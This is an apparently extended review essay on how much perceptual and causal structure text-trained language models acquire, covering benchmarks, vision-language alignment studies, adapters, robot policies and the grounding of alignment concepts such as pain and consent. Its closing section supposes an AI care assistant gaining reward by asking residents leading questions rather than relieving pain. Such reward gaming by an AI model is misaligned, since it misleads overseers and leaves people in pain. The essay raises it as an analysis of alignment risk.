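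A fairer comparison is between a text-only model and a multimodal model built from it. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included several such pairs among the 30 models it tested. The models answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, without pictures. In the four pairs that took this test, image training raised scores by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, with an average of 2.3. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for a group of seven graduate students.

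The totals hide a large difference between kinds of question:

| | Questions about sight | Questions about other senses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (multimodal) | 60.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 59.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen-Max (text-only) | 61.1% | 87.9% |

Qwen-Max did about as well as people on sound, touch, taste and smell, and had the best score of any model on sight. That is strong evidence that text can supply a lot of everyday sensory knowledge.

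The questions about sight were harder in another way, though, because many involved folding shapes, turning digits or working out where parts of the body end up. A question about touch might ask which fruit has the roughest skin, a topic many people have written about. One visual question asked which way the opening of the bottom half faces if someone cuts the number 3 in half horizontally. The answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet said up. Yang and colleagues think people answer such questions by imagining the scene and rarely put the process into words. The visual questions also take more reasoning steps, so the low scores may reflect weak spatial reasoning as much as missing visual knowledge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

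Yang and colleagues also checked whether models' vectors for sensory words lie closer to a synonym than to an antonym. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best, with 72% correct compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence about the senses, because antonyms appear in similar sentences and are often spelled alike. For example, "sugarless" tended to be closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

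Image training therefore seems to have helped these models less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues point out that it usually uses captioned still pictures, which teach a model little about how a scene changes when someone moves or handles things.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Comparing language models with models trained only on images is another way to find out what text conveys. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that text and images both reflect one world, so increasingly capable models should converge on the same representation of it, whichever they learn from. To test this, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then counted how many nearest neighbours each picture and its caption had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with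 the vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) adds that the structure the two kinds of model share also reflects subtle distinctions that people make.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object in *Back into Plato's Cave* that a collection of 1,024 pictures is too sparse. It may contain only two or three cars, so a vision model and a language model will both pick those as neighbours of a car because nothing else is similar. In a larger collection, the vision model can pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

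A vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image-text pairs, but 0.08 in a collection of 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, shared between 3.5 and 6.2 neighbours in collections of a million or more. Agreement between vision and language held up when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that models trained on text and models trained on images form the same broad categories, such as cars and birds, but arrange the details differently.

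Longer captions closed only part of the gap. On a standard set of photographs, the gain levelled off once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement between vision and language models on the overall order of similarities was about 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. But the figure was 77 to 85% when Koepke and colleagues compared only pictures within the same category, so text does convey some of the detail.

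They also reported that the link between a language model's ability and its match with vision models levels off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that this depends on the captions. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between 21 models' scores on a general knowledge test and their match with a vision model was 0.46. With careful, detailed captions it was 0.66, and it stayed at 0.59 when the researchers cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a science test showed a similar link but mathematics scores did not, as expected if the match depends on knowledge about the world.

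*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* gives one reason why captions matter so much.

As that 2026 paper explains, a language model's representation of a caption reflects both what is in the scene and how one person happened to describe it. If a model is sensitive to wording, its representations will therefore seem less similar to a vision model's, even if it represents the scene equally well.

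Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, models trained separately shared more than three of ten neighbours. The overlap is smaller between the picture and text representations of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with text. Two models of the same kind shared about five. Herbst and colleagues also used collections of 1,024 pairs, so the objection about larger collections applies to their results too.

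### What kind of text helps a model to see?

Text-only models can learn visual tasks from surprisingly few images, which suggests that training on text has already prepared them. To find out which kinds of text do this, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different mixtures of text in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They then connected each model to an image encoder, gave all of them the same modest amount of training with images, and tested them on questions about images.

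Text describing what things look like was necessary, but a small amount was enough. Adding more text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept helping until it made up about 75% of the mixture. The best mixture in one search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

Han and colleagues also found that perceiving images and reasoning about them are largely separate abilities. Across 105 models, those that were good at reading text in images and recognising everyday things were not especially good at counting objects or solving visual puzzles. Reasoning ability came mostly from text and carried over to whichever image encoder the researchers attached. Perception depended more on the encoder and on later training with images.

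Average scores across the mixtures in that search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the researchers used one random seed throughout, so the exact percentages may not mean much. The broader pattern is more reliable because it appeared in several experiments. It suggests that text prepares a model to reason about what it sees more than it teaches the model how things look.

### Recovered structure or repeated descriptions?

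A model that matches people's judgments may have recovered perceptual structure, meaning that it has learned how things look, sound or feel relative to one another and can use this for new purposes. Or it may be reproducing descriptions, for example by rating lemons high for taste because people write about how lemons taste. These explanations overlap, because people who perceive the world wrote the descriptions, and a model could combine many of them into a structure that no single description contains. But they lead to different predictions about cases nobody has described, and about whether knowledge from one task carries over to another.

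Ratings are the weakest evidence that text-only models recover the structure of the perceptible world. Xu and colleagues asked the models about people's experience rather than about the world itself. The human ratings are also public, so models may have trained on them. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) describes an attempt to predict such ratings from simple word vectors instead of a large language model, partly to avoid this problem.

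Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tested whether what a model learns from sensorimotor ratings carries over to other words, languages and tasks. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of English words, and the correlation between its similarity table and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on words outside the training set. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model had therefore learned more than the ratings of individual words. Training on sensory information in question-and-answer form improved its ratings much less, so what it learned about rating words was apparently partly separate from what it used to answer questions. GPT-4o-mini is multimodal,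 so its results before the extra training do not show what text alone provides.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues at first looks like better evidence. They gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption, told them to imagine seeing or hearing the scene, and had them write about 100 words. They then averaged each model's internal states across those words and compared the average's nearest neighbours with those in a vision model or a sound model. Telling the largest model to "see" moved it closer to the vision model and further from the sound model, while telling it to "hear" did the reverse.

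One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. Without a prompt to see, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When prompted to see, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other foods.

The description had to suit the scene, since adding random visual words to a caption made the match worse. Rewriting the model's text without sensory words also made it worse. The instruction to see or hear improved the match only when the model had written something. When Wang and colleagues measured the model's response to the prompt and caption alone, the instruction made the match worse. This shows that the model can write an apt description of how something looks, and that its representation of this description resembles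 a vision model's representation of the picture. A model could do both by reproducing human descriptions well. Telling a model to imagine seeing a captioned picture also had only a small practical benefit, raising its score on questions about the picture from 64.8% to 67.1%.

The strongest evidence for recovered structure comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, because they changed what a vision model did. For each word, they found the direction in a language model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the categories of image classifiers that had learned from labelled photographs and had never received text. Then they looked for a rotation R that turned the language model's directions a into the classifier's directions b for nearly 600 category names, by making this sum as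 small as possible:

Σ ‖R a − b‖²

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can work for new categories only if the two arrangements already have similar shapes. Murphy and Brostow tested the rotation on 120 categories, which they had left out of the fitting along with each category's close relatives. When they rotated the language model's direction for one of these categories and added it to the classifier's internal state, the score for that category rose above almost all the others. Directions from the classifier could also steer the language model's choice of words.

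People had chosen the classifier's categories, but the labels didn't show which categories were alike, so the classifier had to learn any similarities from the photographs. The language model had learned a similar arrangement from text, and the arrangement affected what both models did. This is hard to explain if the language model has only memorised separate statements about how things look. However, the researchers had to supply hundreds of matching names to find the rotation, much as the wearer of the colour-sensing wristband needed a tomato and a lemon.

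Yang and colleagues directly tested models on cases that people are unlikely to have described, such as which way half a 3 faces. The text-only models did badly, but so did the multimodal ones, so a lack of pictures was not the main cause.

The results suggest that text-only models recover broad relations, such as which kinds of animal or food are alike, but leave it unclear whether they recover finer detail. Similarly, people blind from birth know that distance makes things harder to see but underestimate how much harder.

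## What changes when a text-trained model gets new inputs or can act?

Developers can give a text-trained model a camera, much as Bach-y-Rita gave one to blind people. If the model can use the pictures after little extra training, its training on text has probably prepared it for them. This is the closest machine counterpart of a sensory substitution experiment, but a different part of the system learns. With a sensory substitution device, the rule that turns pictures into vibration or sound stays the same and the user adapts to it. In the machine experiments, researchers usually freeze the language model's internal settings and train the conversion rule instead.

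### Connecting a camera to a frozen language model

The usual method has five steps:

1. An image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers, converts a photograph into one or more vectors.
2. A small map converts each of these into a vector of the length that the language model uses for tokens.
3. The language model receives the converted vectors, followed by a caption, as if they were all tokens.
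4. The model gives a probability to each word of the caption, which yields the same measure of error as in ordinary training.
5. The training procedure works backwards through the frozen model to find how the converted vectors should change to reduce the error, and adjusts the map accordingly.

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) described an early version in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They trained it on about three million captioned pictures, turning each picture into two vectors. The system then answered 29.5% of questions about new pictures correctly, compared with 26.2% for a version trained with the pictures blacked out, so most of the score came from guessing plausible answers. In one hand-picked example, the system was shown a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. The training captions had general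 words such as "person" in place of names, so that fact must have come from the language model's earlier training on text.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained the image encoder through the language model, so the encoder could have learned to represent pictures in a way that suited that model. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, ruled this out by freezing both the encoder and the language model and training only a linear map between them. A linear map turns a vector x into Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector.

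A small invented example shows why success with such a simple map is informative. Suppose an encoder describes animals with two numbers, one for size and one for living in water:

| | Encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Elephant | (1, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Minnow | (0, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Whale | (1, 1) | ? |

A linear map that gets the first three animals right must put the whale at elephant + minnow − mouse, which is (5, 4). If the language model represents whales near that point, the map works for whales without any training on them. Otherwise, no linear map can get all four right. A more flexible map could put the whale anywhere, so its success would be weaker evidence that the two models already arranged animals alike.

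Real maps have more freedom than this. For one of the encoders that Merullo and colleagues used, W has 3,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 12.6 million. The frozen language model also does a lot of processing on the map's output, so the map only has to produce something the model can use. Even so, the frozen systems described pictures about as well as systems in which the researchers also trained the encoder or parts of the language model.

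### What the encoder contributes

How well the connection worked depended heavily on the encoder's own training. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the captions for animal pictures named the right animal:

| Encoder | Earlier training | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | pictures with captions | 59% |
| NFRN50 | pictures labelled by category | 43% |
| BEIT | pictures alone | 13% |
| Untrained network | none | 0.4% |

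Captions that named the wrong animal usually named a similar one, and this was as true for BEIT as for CLIP. The language model and an encoder trained without words therefore seem to share representations of broad properties, such as size and habitat, but not of the finer categories that words pick out. A version of BEIT with further training on labelled pictures produced captions about as good as CLIP's.

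An encoder trained on captions has already learned to arrange pictures by how people describe them, so we would expect it to fit a language model. Encoders trained on pictures alone better test what text contributes. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined three encoders to three frozen language models. On a scale from 1 to 10, captions averaged 6.8 with the two encoders trained with text and 4.4 with DINOv2, which was trained without it.

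The representations inside the language models differed less than the captions did. Krojer and colleagues compared the vector for each patch of a picture with the vectors the model produced for words in about three million captions. For example, a patch showing a church tower lay close to "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks. In almost all the pairings, including those with DINOv2, GPT-5 judged that 60 to 85% of patches had at least one fitting word among their five nearest neighbours. Replacing the map with a linear one made little difference. The researchers did not test whether these resemblances affect what the models write.

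In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found that visual inputs matched the language model's own features only around the 18th of its 26 layers. This seems to conflict with Krojer and colleagues' finding that pictures entering the model most resemble text that it has already partly processed. But Venhoff and colleagues compared pictures and language at the same layer, while Krojer and colleagues allowed matches between layers. Both results suggest that the map supplies something more like a word in context than a word on its own.

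The method also works with a much larger model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training a map with 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test with pictures from many academic subjects, the model scored 42.3% without the pictures and 56.8% with them. Guessing would give 12.2%. Pictures helped a lot in accounting, where they contained figures that the questions left out, but not in art.

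With smaller language models and the same encoder, scores rose from 31.9% to 45.3% as model size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, but a 32-billion-parameter model did no better. Scores without pictures hardly changed, so the larger models apparently made better use of the same visual signal.

However, Lee and colleagues found that the encoder and map, rather than the language model, picked out objects. In a picture of a dog on grass, the map's output vectors already distinguished the dog from the background almost perfectly, and the language model's 78 layers added very little. The encoder came from a multimodal model, so it had already been part of a system that used language. The combined system also could not compare several pictures at once at first. Pictures raised its score on such tasks by only 1.8 percentage points, and nearly half its responses contained no usable answer.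 Training the map on 1,000 examples of matching points across two pictures raised accuracy on that task from 26% to 56%.

The language model contributes little to picking out objects, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that text prepares a model more for reasoning about pictures than for perceiving them. When they left out image-training examples that exercised perception, scores fell most on tasks such as reading text in pictures. Scores fell much less when they left out examples that exercised reasoning.

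### Speech and sensor readings

Sound is a sharper test of how much structure a language model already has. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) joined a frozen speech encoder to a frozen language model with one linear layer. On clear recordings, the system got only 2.98% of words wrong. The language model had trained on images as well as text, but two text-only models also accepted speech through such a layer.

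The researchers then tried to pass speech on to a second language model through another linear map. This worked when they fitted the map on converted speech but failed when they fitted it only on words or text. Across 113 versions and 628,167 attempts, the map fitted only on words or text never got the error rate for an utterance below 50%. Matching the two models' words is not enough to determine where speech signals should go. The models may still have structure that speech can use, but finding it takes examples of speech.

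Other sensors have fewer paired examples to learn from. In *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, İnce, Martins and Mac Aodha (2025) trained a network on text, speech, sound and video so that it could produce a suitable map for a new kind of input from a few samples. This method reduced the number of examples needed for inputs such as satellite images and motion-sensor readings.

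A simpler way to add a sensor is to write its readings as text, such as "distance to wall: 75 cm", which requires no encoder or map. The label also identifies what the number measures, much as experimenters told Kim and Zatorre's informed participants how the vOICe works. A correct response therefore shows that the model can apply what it has learned from text about distances and walls, not that it could work out what an unlabelled signal is about. But unlike the sentences the model trained on, the reading depends on the sensor's current distance from a particular wall.

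If a model receives both a written reading and a picture, it also has to decide how much to trust each. Xie and Alanwar tested this with six vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. Each model had to estimate the position of a mark on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. The sentence gave a range, and the researchers varied the width of the range and the clarity of the picture. If the typical errors are σ₁ for the picture and σ₂ for the sentence, and both follow a bell curve, the best weight for the picture is

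w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With errors of 0.10 for the picture and 0.05 for the sentence, the picture's weight, w, is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. If the mark's estimated position is 0.60 from the picture and 0.50 from the sentence, the best combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52.

All six models gave the picture more weight when they should have, but the increase ranged from 23 to 99% of the ideal increase, or 11 to 82% when the researchers treated every position in the stated range as equally likely. Between 39 and 78% of answers were exactly the middle of the range, so the models often seem to have relied on the sentence and ignored the picture.

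Xie and Alanwar describe a more extreme case in audio models. In recordings where the words contradicted the voice, such as a young adult saying "I am an elderly adult", 12 models followed the words 64% of the time and the voice 6 to 31% of the time. This was partly because encoders trained to transcribe speech discard much of the information about pitch and speaker. Even when that information reached the language model, its answer could still follow the words.

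### Robots that ignore a channel

Some robots use a language model that has been joined to an image encoder and trained on demonstrations to output movements. The resulting program, which chooses the robot's actions, is called a policy. Xie and Alanwar tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in simulated scenes where a robot arm handles household objects.

In one set of scenes, the same layout allowed ten tasks, so only the instruction identified the right one. In another, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the layout gave the task away. The researchers kept each scene as it was but swapped in the instruction for a different task that was possible there:

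| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone identified the task: did the instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| Layout identified the task: did the instructed task | 0% | 28% |
| Layout identified the task: did the layout's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| Layout identified the task: did neither | almost never | 42% |

OpenVLA-OFT could follow instructions, but it did not use them in scenes where the layout had been enough to identify the task during training. A single version trained on both these scenes and scenes where the instruction was needed behaved the same way. When the layout identified the task, replacing the instruction with gibberish left its success rate at 97 to 100%. An ordinary test in these scenes would therefore have given it an excellent score without revealing that the words had no effect. π0.5 still responded to the instructions, but when they conflicted with the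 layout, it often completed neither task.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a policy depend on a new visual cue. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training picture, with a different colour for each task, so the square alone identified the task. The policy never learned to use it. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The researchers attribute this to the model's existing ability to use instructions, which left little error for the square to reduce.

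A model can therefore have an input channel without using it. This matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference, which requires training to select a state because it carries information about something. If the layout always reveals the task, training does little to make a policy connect the word "bowl" with the bowl on the table. Adding a camera makes that connection possible, but the training examples must also require it. The evidence covers only two families of policy, both in simulation, and they behaved differently, so the training method matters too.

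Robot control does not have to start from language. Xie and Alanwar describe V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories where it had not trained, it picked up and placed objects successfully 65 to 80% of the time, depending on the object. Xie and Alanwar think the only clear benefit of language to a robot policy is that it lets the policy follow new instructions.

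### Can passive data teach a system to act?

The robot policies learned from demonstrations, without any trial and error. A common objection to such passive learning is that it can show which things occur together but not what would happen if someone intervened.

Suppose a barometer's needle follows the air pressure exactly and points low on 30% of days. Storms come on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. Someone who observes a low needle should expect a storm with a probability of 80%. But if someone pushes the needle down every day, whatever the pressure, storms come on

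0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

or 31% of days, the same as before, because the needle doesn't cause them. If it did, pushing it down every day would bring storms on 80% of days. The records of an observer who never touched the needle could look exactly the same in both cases.

Besides observations, people write about what they tried and what happened, for example that tapping the barometer did not change the weather. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system can learn how to experiment from such records, as long as it can act after training.

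In one study, a network learned to imitate an expert that faced a new system of five linked variables each time. The expert first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. Variable D never affected E in training but was the main influence on E in the tests, so the network had to discover this link through its own experiments. It still came close to the best possible score, and its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

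The network had learned how to find causes, not only the particular causes in its training data. In a follow-up experiment, it could not find them during the tests by observation alone and had to intervene. It also learned which experiments to run. When a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, it tested only those, even in combinations absent from its training.

Unlike the mice in the yoked experiment, this passive learner had a record of which action produced which change. This resembles Briscoe's requirement that passive device users know how the sensor moved. The resemblance is only partial because the network received tidy lists of variables and actions and did not have to discover what counted as an action.

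Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to change objects and choose among them to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of these three features mattered. Chinchilla could then handle cases where the third mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on cases where one of the first two features mattered.

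Passive training can therefore teach some of what a system needs to act. These experiments were small and included clear demonstrations of how to experiment, which text in general provides less reliably. Lampinen and colleagues still expect actively trained systems to be more robust than passively trained ones.

### What trial and error adds

A system that only imitates experts learns little about recovering from its own mistakes, because experts rarely make the same ones. Suppose it has a 1% chance of error at each step. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so in most tasks of that length it reaches situations that its training did not cover. Training by trial and error puts the system in those situations and rewards it for getting out of them.

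A text-only model that can act in a software environment has some control over its input. It can list the files in a folder, delete one and list them again, and the second list will be shorter because of the deletion. Its actions change its input in regular ways, though that input is still text. If the model is trained with a reward that depends on whether a program runs, its success depends on the program, not on what people have written about it. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, such training could select internal states because they track files and programs, without a human judging the results.

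The reward still determines what the training selects for. Lee and colleagues used trial and error to improve their image maps, giving models mathematics problems as pictures and rewarding their answers. For the smaller models, half the reward was for a correct answer and half for written reasoning in the right format, so a wrong answer could still earn half. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMMU-Pro rose from 26.5% to 31.9%, while the 32-billion-parameter model's hardly changed. The researchers think this training mainly restored step-by-step reasoning that the earlier image training had suppressed.

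Trial and error on a computer gives a model direct experience of only a few kinds of things. It can learn what "delete" does by deleting files, but it still learns about "heavy" or "hot" from what people have written.

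## Which concepts does alignment need, and can text supply them?

A model that has learned about heat only from text can still give good advice about a stove, and someone can correct it when it is wrong. Alignment requires more, because developers want a model to recognise harm in situations that nobody has checked.

Alignment researchers are often vague about which concepts a model would have to recognise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most do not define values and instead rely heavily on preferences, which can reduce a complicated concept to a choice between two answers. Researchers are also replacing human judges with language models, so text may supply both a model's idea of harm and the standard for judging that idea.

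You can't tell from a preference between two answers whether the judge cared about pain, politeness or grammar. It helps to look at particular concepts to find out what text can supply. Pain, physical harm, consent, honesty and human control are a useful set because they depend on very different things.

### What the five concepts depend on

| Concept | Sensation | Social practice | Particular people and events |
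|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Central, since pain is something a person feels | Affects how people show and describe it | Who is in pain, and is it happening now? |
| Physical harm | Matters in part, since injuries usually hurt | Settles borderline cases, such as tattoos and boxing | Whose body is injured, and what caused it? |
| Consent | Matters little | Central, since rules determine what counts as agreeing | Did this person agree to this act, and do they still? |
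| Honesty | Matters little | Determines what counts as a claim, a joke or a lie | What does this speaker believe? |
| Human control | Matters little | Determines who has authority | Can these people stop this system? |

Pain and physical harm often occur together, but a surgeon can cut an anaesthetised patient without causing pain, and a migraine can hurt badly without causing injury. Someone could learn much of the concept of physical harm from medical textbooks and accident reports without knowing what any injury feels like.

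Consent consists largely of rules. A patient who agrees to an operation on the left knee has not agreed to one on the right, and agreement under threat doesn't count. People teach and argue about these rules in words, and a court judgment about consent is part of the practice it describes. Text is therefore a much better source for consent than for pain, though an incomplete one, because people also refuse without words, for example by stiffening or pulling away.

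Honesty depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who says that a train leaves at six, and believes it, is honest even if the train leaves at five. A model can learn this concept from text, but being honest requires it to match its statements to its own internal states, which the people who wrote its training text knew nothing about.

Human control depends on rules about authority and on whether the equipment works. A shutdown switch can be broken for a long time while the manual still states that an operator can shut the system down.

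All five concepts have to pick out particular people and events. No amount of training text can connect them to a resident who falls tonight, so the model needs current input, such as a camera feed or a message from someone in the room.

With any of these concepts, a model could go wrong in at least three ways. It could misapply the concept in a new case, for example by missing pain that most people would notice. It could classify cases correctly but have a goal that concerns only descriptions, so that a false report that the pain is gone would satisfy the goal as well as relieving the pain would. Or it could correctly identify that someone is in pain and do nothing about it.

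### Judging pain without having felt it

Of the five concepts, pain depends most on sensation, so it is the hardest test of whether a learner can apply a concept correctly without the usual experience. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, are born with abnormal pain fibres and cannot feel physical pain. They have language, a body and their other senses, but must learn about pain from other people.

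*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared patients who have this condition with people who feel pain normally. The study had 12 patients, according to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a post on the blog The Neurocritic. None of them winced, pulled away or felt discomfort when the researchers pricked and pinched their skin or exposed it to temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

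Everyone rated the pain of imaginary situations from 1 to 10, both for themselves and for someone else. The situations included a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from people's faces and rated video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar. The clips did not show the injured person's face or include cries of pain.

| Task | What participants had to go on | How the patients compared |
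|---|---|---|
| Imaginary situations | a verbal description | no difference in rating other people's pain |
| Faces | an expression of pain | very similar |
| Accident clips | the event alone | lower and more variable ratings, with a weaker emotional reaction |

The patients did well when someone had put the situation into words or when the injured person's face showed pain. They did worse when they had to judge how much a fall would hurt from the fall alone. With only 12 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference on the first two tasks, but the contrast with the third is informative.

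A text-only model answering the questionnaire is in much the same position as these patients, since people often write about how much dentistry hurts. The accident clips are more like the cases that worry alignment researchers, where no one has described the pain. The patients still recognised that the accidents hurt, but tended to underestimate how much. Blind people similarly underestimated how much distance affects visibility.

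Patients who scored higher on a general test of emotional empathy also rated the pain higher, both for faces and for accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people can recognise and care about pain without having felt it normally, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathic enough to compensate.

Danziger later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that two regions associated with pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, were active in both groups. These regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on their experience of emotional pain. Only among the patients, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in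 areas that people use to take someone else's perspective.

*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions two other explanations. The two regions may respond to anything important, painful or not, and the patients' brains may have developed differently because of their condition. But if the patients did draw on grief, they understood an unfamiliar kind of suffering through a familiar one. Their success would then be weaker evidence about a text-only model, because nobody has shown that a language model has any suffering to draw on.

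Some people with the condition find other people's pain hard to understand. Macmillan's book extract *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes a man called Paul who, as a child, broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't let him have snacks before dinner. "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself," he says.

A sensory substitution device for pain might show whether another signal could provide what is missing. Lorimer Moseley, a pain researcher at the University of South Australia, has speculated about training a newborn to experience pain in association with some other sensory cue. He points out that the experiment would be unethical and says he cannot predict its result.

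Evidence on models comes mostly from tasks like the questionnaire. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) found that models' ratings agree closely with people's. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that models are more accurate when rating how good or exciting things are than when rating bodily features. But a model could agree with people about how upsetting something is without being able to detect suffering that nobody has pointed out.

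*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and models rated the seriousness of errors in image descriptions. Several models, including GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models, marked descriptions down for getting a person's gender wrong but, unlike people, were lenient about wrong colours. The researchers suggest that the models had learned social norms but lacked the perceptual grounding to judge colour errors as people do.

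That explanation fits the difference between consent and pain, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-4o had trained on images, so a lack of images cannot be the whole reason. Training on human preferences may also have made models especially careful about gender. Another model, Doubao, ranked the errors in the same order as people, though it did not always separate them clearly.

### Recognising something without feeling anything about it

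Device users had the opposite problem to Danziger's patients, in that they recognised things that mattered to them but felt nothing. *Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) reports that experienced blind users of the touch devices could perceive faces and printed pictures but were very disappointed by the experience. An erotic photograph had no emotional effect on them, and perceiving a wife's or girlfriend's face was unpleasant because it carried no feeling.

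Bach-y-Rita and colleagues compare this to swearing in a language learned as an adult, when a speaker knows what the words mean but doesn't feel their force. They think feelings might develop with long use. A blind baby using a device smiled on recognising a toy and reached for it, and a blind ten-year-old was enchanted by a flickering candle flame. These are anecdotes, and the baby may have smiled because it already knew the toy by touch.

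A blurred image could be part of the reason. In *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings*, Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues cite a test in which trained users of a touch device had an average acuity of 20/430, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can make out at 430 feet. But they doubt a sharper image would be enough. Even if a screen displayed everything the nose detects in a rose, looking at it would probably not give the pleasure of smelling one.

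They also describe S.B., a man who lost his sight at 10 months and regained it through surgery at 52. He could recognise facial expressions, but they carried no emotional message for him, and sightseeing bored him. He was using his own eyes, so a poor device cannot explain his lack of emotional response. Deroy and Auvray count the missing feelings as another difference between using a device and ordinary perception, though they acknowledge similar reports from people who gained sight after cataract surgery. Those people could see, so a lack of feeling does not show that device users fail to perceive.

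Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues (2004) offer a social explanation in *Sensory Substitution: Limits and Perspectives*. Users have nearly always worked alone with a device, surrounded by sighted people who do not share their new way of perceiving. Lenay and colleagues suspect that things acquire emotional value through a history shared with others, and that inferring a link between a shape and a pleasure or pain is not enough. If they are right, reading that a certain expression means agony would not make the expression distressing.

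An aligned model may not need to find anything distressing, as long as information about pain affects its choices in the right way. The device reports are still relevant because they show that people can recognize something accurately without feeling its importance to them. The users knew whose face was in front of the camera and cared about her, but the new signal did not evoke those feelings, at least at first.

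### Making a goal about pain and not about reports of it

Suppose a care home with 20 residents rewards an AI assistant for each resident who reports being comfortable. Half the residents are in pain. Those who are not in pain always say that they are comfortable, and those who are in pain say so 30% of the time, perhaps to avoid making a fuss. If N residents are free of pain and a resident in pain reports comfort with probability q, the expected number of good reports is

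R = N + q × (20 − N)

The assistant can raise R by relieving pain, which increases N. It can also ask leading questions, such as "You're comfortable now, aren't you?", which increase q. With invented numbers, the options look like this:

| What the assistant does | Free of pain (N) | Chance that a resident in pain reports comfort (q) | Expected good reports (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.3 | 13 |
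| Relieves five residents' pain | 15 | 0.3 | 16.5 |
| Asks leading questions | 10 | 0.9 | 19 |
| Does both | 15 | 0.9 | 19.5 |

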